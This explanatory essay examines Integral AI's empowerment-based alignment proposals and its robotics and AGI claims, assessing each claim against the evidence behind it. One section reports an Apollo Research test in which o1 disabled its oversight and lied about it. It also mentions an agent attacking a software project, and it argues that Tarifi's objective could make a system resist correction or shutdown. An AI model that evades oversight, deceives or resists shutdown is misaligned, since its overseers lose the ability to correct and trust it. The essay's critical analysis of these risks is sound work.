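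E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, S′ is the resulting state, I is the information that one gives about the other, and the maximum is over all the probabilities the agent could assign to its actions. If four doors lead to four different rooms, a person's choice of door determines the outcome, so empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four lead to the same room, the choice makes no difference and empowerment is 0 bits. It is also 0 if each door leads to a room at random, because the person can't control which room they reach.

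Several researchers have tried to turn human empowerment into a goal for AI. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an AI that increases people's ability to bring about whatever they might come to want. The AI doesn't have to guess their present goals, which are uncertain and may change, but it needs a decent world model to plan with. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes a more modest version for coding, in which the assistant writes the predictable parts of the code and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer.

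Empowerment captures Tarifi's "power" fairly well but hardly reflects his "benevolence", since a burglar with a master key has a great deal of empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant serving one user can reduce the empowerment of bystanders, so adding more helpful agents does not automatically make a group freer.

Adding up everyone's empowerment does not solve this. Suppose one plan gives Ann 16 outcomes to choose from and Ben only one, while another gives each of them four. In bits, the first plan gives 4 + 0 and the second 2 + 2, so both total 4. Adding the square roots of the bits gives 2 for the first plan and about 2.8 for the second, so the equal plan scores higher. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) works out a fair way to combine power across people and over time. The square root is only an illustration, but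 any such rule involves an ethical choice about whose freedom counts and how much.

Tarifi answers such conflicts by saying that a free agent is benevolent by definition, so it pursues everyone else's freedom along with its own. He adds that destroying one's ecosystem is "shooting yourself in the foot", because it sacrifices the long term for the short. This is a good argument for restraint in an agent that depends on others, but it is much weaker for a superintelligence that could run its own factories and power stations. Such a system's benevolence would have to come from the definition alone.

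### The alignment economy

Tarifi proposes an "alignment economy" to handle conflicts between a user's wishes and general freedom. An action would cost more the further it departs from freedom, and people would earn money for actions that increase freedom. The idea resembles a pollution tax combined with a subsidy for cleaning up, extended to everything people do.

Romero asked how an AI would tell a request for a cancer cure from a request for a biological weapon. Tarifi answered that every agent would support its user while keeping freedom for the world as its highest intention, and that harmful actions would be expensive. Price alone is a weak defence against a weapon, since a rich buyer might pay it. A high enough price amounts to a refusal, but the system still has to recognise the harm, and some laboratory steps are used to make both medicines and weapons. The system must also prevent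 users from replacing its highest intention with their own.

Romero could imagine an AI calculating the prices but not people going along with them, given the history of human government. Tarifi agreed that this was the hard part. He would start with a single group that accepts the prices among its members, let others join, and rely on the system to outperform its competitors as it grew. He would not impose the system, because people have to choose freedom for it to count as freedom.

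However, a voluntary scheme would mostly attract people it has to pay. If cleaning a river earned $100 and polluting it cost $100, ten cleaners might join while the polluters stayed out, and the group would owe $1,000 with no income from charges. Membership would need another benefit large enough to make polluters accept the charges, such as access to very capable AI agents. Tarifi did not give Romero a timetable or a sequence of steps, and said he could only "plant seeds" by writing, talking and perhaps starting local systems.

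### Whether drives have to be added

All of this assumes that the system has no strong aims beyond those its makers and users give it. According to Romero, Tarifi believes that evolution gave animals their drives and that an AGI will lack such drives unless somebody puts them in. Tarifi complains that researchers keep projecting human and animal motives onto machines. Romero called Tarifi's view the most logically consistent conclusion but doubted it was right. He thought motivation might emerge along with intelligence, perhaps because people supply both the training data and the tasks.

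Romero's evidence was a test of OpenAI's o1 by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception. In about 5% of cases, the model disabled its oversight after learning it might be shut down, then lied about it. He saw this as "a kind of survival instinct". But the testers had told the model to pursue a particular goal above all else. A model can't reach its goal while switched off, so it may resist a shutdown even without a survival instinct.

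In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described a test in which an AI agent attacked a real software project, which the agent's developer had not intended. Such cases are better evidence that agents choose harmful means to a given goal than that they develop drives of their own. The difference may matter little for safety, because a broad goal generates sub-goals, as Tarifi accepts, and staying switched on is useful for almost any of them.

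Tarifi's proposed goal makes this problem worse, because power and self-maintenance are two of its four parts. A system that considered itself essential to everyone's freedom would have a reason to protect itself from people trying to correct it. His principle that nobody should force freedom on people counts against such resistance, but he applied it to how people would adopt the system and did not discuss an off switch. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* notes that researchers usually treat a willingness to accept human correction as a separate requirement. Tarifi's definition of freedom does not include one, so whether people could switch the system off might depend on the system's own estimate of what their freedom requires.

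## What the robots and the "AGI-capable" model have been shown to do

Tarifi tests his ideas on robots because, he argues, AI affects the real world through physical action. He told Romero that a robot is "any controllable physical tool", which includes cars, drones and elevators. He also called robotics "a really nice toy problem" for focusing the company's algorithms.

Robots are a good test in one respect, because a robot that misjudges a cup will drop it, while a language model can write sensibly about a cup it has never seen. But robot demonstrations are easy to read too much into, as Tarifi pointed out when Romero praised the "incredible tech" of Boston Dynamics, a company known for its walking robots. Tarifi found the demonstrations "cool and impressive and inspiring" but thought the traditional control methods behind them would not scale. By that standard, how well Integral AI's robots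 perform a task matters less than how they learned it and how much work the next task would take.

### One model, many bodies

Tarifi told Romero that Silicon Valley investors think robotics is hard because developers have to collect data for every kind of robot. This makes humanoid robots attractive, since data from one humanoid is useful for the next. Tarifi thinks a model that understands the world needs only a little practice with each new body. After ten types of robot, he said, "the 11th robot will be even easier". He expects a "Cambrian explosion" of different robot bodies.

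This is plausible because a cup tips over the same way whether a steel gripper or a rubber hand pushes it, so a model has to learn that only once. The effect of a motor command does depend on the body, since the same shoulder turn moves a long arm's hand further than a short arm's. But a model that has controlled ten arms of different lengths could learn how length matters, then work out the length of an eleventh from a few test movements. This would be little help with a drone, so the claim is much easier to believe for similar factory arms than for everything Tarifi counts as a robot.

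Tarifi presented this as something the company had found, but he did not tell Romero which robots it had used or how long each took to train. A good test would measure the practice time for each new robot and repeat the experiment with the robots in a different order. Otherwise the eleventh robot might need little practice only because it closely resembles the tenth.

Another group has reported a similar ability. *Genie Envisioner*, which is unrelated to Google DeepMind's Genie 3, describes a world model for robots that works across different bodies "with minimal supervision". This makes Tarifi's claim more believable. But the model generates video and was trained on more than a million recorded episodes of robots handling objects, so transfer between bodies is evidence for a design based on the neocortex only if Integral AI can achieve it with much less data.

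### Weighing powder for Denso

The best-documented use of Integral AI's technology is AI Imitation Learning, a program for industrial robots that Denso Wave began shipping on 1 April 2021. SEISANZAI Japan's *DENSO WAVE develops AI software for robo* (2021) credits Integral AI with the program's core engine and gives the example of weighing green tea powder. Rules for this job are hard to write because powder clumps, and the same movement can lift a different amount each time.

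Denso Wave's own description comes from an engineer's talk on robots in food factories, Sawada (2024), *食品工場における産業用ロボット導入の取組み*. Together with SEISANZAI Japan's report, it shows how a robot learns the task:

1. A person guides a small robot arm called COBOTTA through the task, or writes a program that produces the movements.
2. The software records the camera images, the angle of each joint and the reading on the scale at the same moments.
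3. The AI engine trains a model on these recordings.
4. When the robot works alone, the model predicts the next movement from the current images, angles and weight, and sends a command to each joint.

In the powder example, the model chooses whether to scoop or stir. It also determines where and at what angle to scoop, or how deep to stir. Sawada describes the intended customer as someone who knows the job well but nothing about AI.

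Denso Wave was still presenting the software to manufacturers almost three years after its release, which suggests it considered the product useful. But Sawada's slides do not include a success rate, a typical weighing error or the number of demonstrations the robot needed. A robot that weighs 1,000 portions a day and gets 99% of them right would still get ten wrong each day.

The Denso software is weak evidence for the model that Integral AI announced in 2025. The engine was on sale by April 2021, the year the company was founded, so it came before most of the company's work. Denso Wave had also been developing robots that learn by imitation with another supplier. The Japanese AI company ExaWizards (2019) announced in December 2019 that Denso Wave was using its technology for this purpose.

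### Planning for Honda

Integral AI's demonstration for Honda's research and development arm was about planning. *Integral AI Unveils Genesis* compares the methods to those of OpenAI's o1 and AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo searched through possible sequences of moves and used neural networks to decide which to explore. The o1 model works through a problem at length before it answers.

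RoboHorizon's *Integral AI Claims AGI Breakthrough With 'World Model'* (2025) describes the Honda task as coordinating real logistics and planning systems. The article is unsigned and does not cite Honda.

Planning deliveries is harder than planning moves in Go in one important way, because lorries may arrive late and the planner has to allow for delays and change the plan when they happen. A Go program can predict exactly what the board will look like after any move because the rules are fixed. Manufacturers already have scheduling software that handles delays, so to show an improvement, Integral AI would need to run its system and the existing software on the same orders and compare cost and delivery times. The Genesis announcement has no such comparison and does not give the size of the planning problem.

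### Genesis and its list of skills

In February 2025 Integral AI announced that Genesis, its platform for Universal Operators, had "already mastered" pouring liquids, scooping powder, cutting, picking, packing, handling wires and industrial assembly. An operator starts with skills the company has refined in earlier applications. It can then learn new ones from a person, through what the company calls "intuitive interfaces", or by itself, through "safe, intelligent trials".

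These are useful factory skills, and some are difficult. A wire, for example, changes shape whenever a robot touches it. But the announcement does not separate the skills that people taught from those the operators learned on their own. Powder scooping closely resembles the Denso application, which relied on demonstrations.

Tarifi's objection to judging a system by a long list of existing skills applies to this list too. If the seventh skill had needed far less practice than the first, that would be better evidence that the system had learned how to learn.

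The company planned to launch Genesis publicly in 2025 and invited developers to apply for a private test version. In March 2026 The Star reported that the launch was planned for "later this year". There was no public sign of a launch by early December 2026. Genesis AI, which makes a robot model called GENE-26.5, is a different company.

### The December 2025 announcement

On 8 December 2025, Integral AI announced the "successful testing" of its AGI-capable model and an "interactive sandbox", a contained environment for trying out software, to showcase it. The company also said that robots had acquired new skills "in real-world environments without human supervision". It did not identify the robots, the skills or the people who watched the tests.

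The most detailed description of the sandbox is in *The Silent AGI Breakthrough?*, a blog post that needs to be read with caution because it is unsigned and gives the wrong founding year for the company. In the first of the three demonstrations it describes, a simulated agent explores an unfamiliar house and answers questions such as whether someone left a laptop there. The agent simulates several routes and takes the one most likely to provide the answer. The second demonstration imitates eye movements, identifying an object from a few small patches of an image to save computing power.

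The third is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes crates onto marked squares. The player cannot pull crates, so pushing one into the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable. According to the blog, the model first solves puzzles by slow search and then learns to make good moves quickly, much as Tarifi described for chess. RoboHorizon reports Tarifi's claim that the model learned the rules and reached a professional level just by playing.

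Sokoban is a reasonable test of planning, but AI systems could already play it. *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) examines a kind of network that other researchers had trained on the game in 2019. That network learned by trial and reward, without a separate world model, and solved more puzzles when it had extra computing steps before its first move. Success at Sokoban therefore does not show that a system has a world model like the one Tarifi describes. The number of games Integral AI's model had to play to learn Sokoban would be more informative, especially compared with the same figure for other systems.

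Some coverage went further than the announcement. RoboHorizon reported that the model had met all three of the company's conditions for AGI in a closed test environment. Andrew Chapados, in Blaze Media's *NO HANDS*, understood the company to be claiming that the model had passed its own tests. Integral AI itself wrote that the conditions had served as "developmental benchmarks" and that the system learned "safely, efficiently, and reliably". This implies success, but the company did not publish a result for any of the conditions.

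### Learning without data or help

The first condition, that a system must teach itself new skills without existing datasets or human intervention, is stricter than Tarifi's definition of January 2025. Taken literally, it rules out any model trained on a collection of videos, even if the videos are unrelated to the new skill. That is hard to reconcile with Tarifi's view that robots, like people, should learn a lot by watching others. The company may mean only that there must be no dataset for the new skill, which would be a more practical standard.

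"Human intervention" also needs a definition. If a robot knocks a cup off the table while practising, someone may have to put it back before the robot can try again, even though this teaches the robot nothing.

The December announcement does not describe a fair test. In such a test, outsiders would choose the task after the company had finished training its model, so that nobody could prepare for it. The company would disclose the model's training data, and the testers would record every time a person helped.

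Three months later, Tarifi still described a robot that teaches itself to make coffee on request as the next step. This suggests that the robots could not yet learn an everyday task from a single request. It does not necessarily contradict the announcement, because they might have taught themselves simpler skills by December.

Tarifi wants a robot to hear a request and then learn the skill needed to fill it, which is harder than taking orders in ordinary language. Sawada's slides from January 2024 already include a coffee-blending robot that takes such orders and uses AI skills to fill them, though the slides do not credit the robot to Integral AI.

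### Learning without accidents

The second condition is that learning must not involve "catastrophic risks or unintended side effects". RoboHorizon gives Tarifi's example of a robot that must not burn down the kitchen while learning to cook. Chapados wrote, fairly, that it was unclear what the risks or side effects might be. A burned kitchen fails the test, but spilling a few coffee beans is also an unintended side effect, and human cooks often spill things.

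To make the condition testable, the company would have to specify, before the robot starts, which accidents count and how often each may happen. Even 300 independent trials without an accident would give 95% confidence only that the accident rate is below about 1%. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without an accident. At five minutes each, those trials would take one robot about 104 days of continuous work.

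Simulation makes it much faster to test how safely a system learns, but only for accidents that the simulation represents correctly. Sokoban could be a simple first test. A careful learner could notice early that it cannot pull crates and conclude that it should avoid pushing them into corners, instead of ruining puzzle after puzzle to find this out. Counting the puzzles a learner ruins before it masters the game would measure how safely it learns, but accounts of the sandbox do not include that number.

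The company also calls this condition "reliable mastery", so the robot must keep the skill after learning it. That depends on the company's unproven solution to catastrophic forgetting.

### The energy budget

The third condition is that learning a skill must take no more total energy than a human needs to learn it. A system could pass or fail depending on whether the totals include the machine's pre-training and the person's upbringing.

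Integral AI has not published its own figures, so the ones in this example are only illustrative. A company pre-trains a model on eight 700-watt processors for 30 days, using about 4,030 kilowatt-hours (kWh). The model then learns a new skill in two hours on one processor, using 1.4 kWh. The human learner is 20 years old, has a brain that runs on 20 watts, and practises for 100 hours.

| What counts | Person | Machine | Does the machine pass? |
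|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 2 kWh | 1.4 kWh | Yes |
| The person's practice, but all of the machine's training | 2 kWh | about 4,030 kWh | No, by a factor of about 2,000 |
| Practice, upbringing and pre-training, brain only | about 3,510 kWh | about 4,030 kWh | No, by about 15% |
| The same, with the whole body at 100 watts | about 17,540 kWh | about 4,030 kWh | Yes |
| Brain only, with upbringing and pre-training shared among 1,000 skills | 5.5 kWh | 5.4 kWh | Yes, barely |

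Dividing the earlier energy among many skills seems fairest, because childhood and pre-training both prepare the learner for more than one task. But the result then depends on how many skills each learner later acquires and what counts as a separate skill. A much larger model could also fail by a wide margin. Pre-training one on 1,000 processors for the same 30 days would take about 504,000 kWh, or 504 kWh for each of 1,000 skills.

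The table also leaves out the energy used by cooling and by the robot itself. An arm that draws 200 watts uses 2 kWh in ten hours, excluding computing. A fair comparison that includes the arm's motors would also include the person's muscles, which raises the human energy budget for 100 hours of practice to 10 kWh.

Integral AI does not explain in its announcement what the "total energy cost" of learning includes. The announcement also gives no energy figure for any skill, so nobody can apply even the most generous version of the test.

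### Reactions

The announcement received little attention at first. The blog post *The Silent AGI Breakthrough?* says Tarifi's X post about it had about 565 views when the YouTube channel TheAIGRID covered the claim. The blog post mainly criticizes the company for offering no peer-reviewed paper, code or public access to the model, and no comparison with other systems on standard tests.

Danaylov, the most enthusiastic named commentator, wrote that he "simply couldn't stop" saying "Wow" during his interview with Tarifi. He found the claim credible based on Tarifi's explanation and did not report testing the model. He later called the claims "extremely bold", a more cautious description, without withdrawing that view.

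Chapados, the most clearly identifiable sceptic, is a journalist who also covers sport and entertainment. The published reactions include no detailed assessment by a named AI researcher. *The Silent AGI Breakthrough?* refers to an MIT Technology Review article about the system, but that article is hard to trace and cannot serve as one.

Integral AI's best defence is that it never claimed its work was finished. As a small company, it can reasonably say that it cannot yet afford to train a very large model. But it could measure, at little extra cost, how much electricity, practice time and human help one robot needs to learn one new skill.
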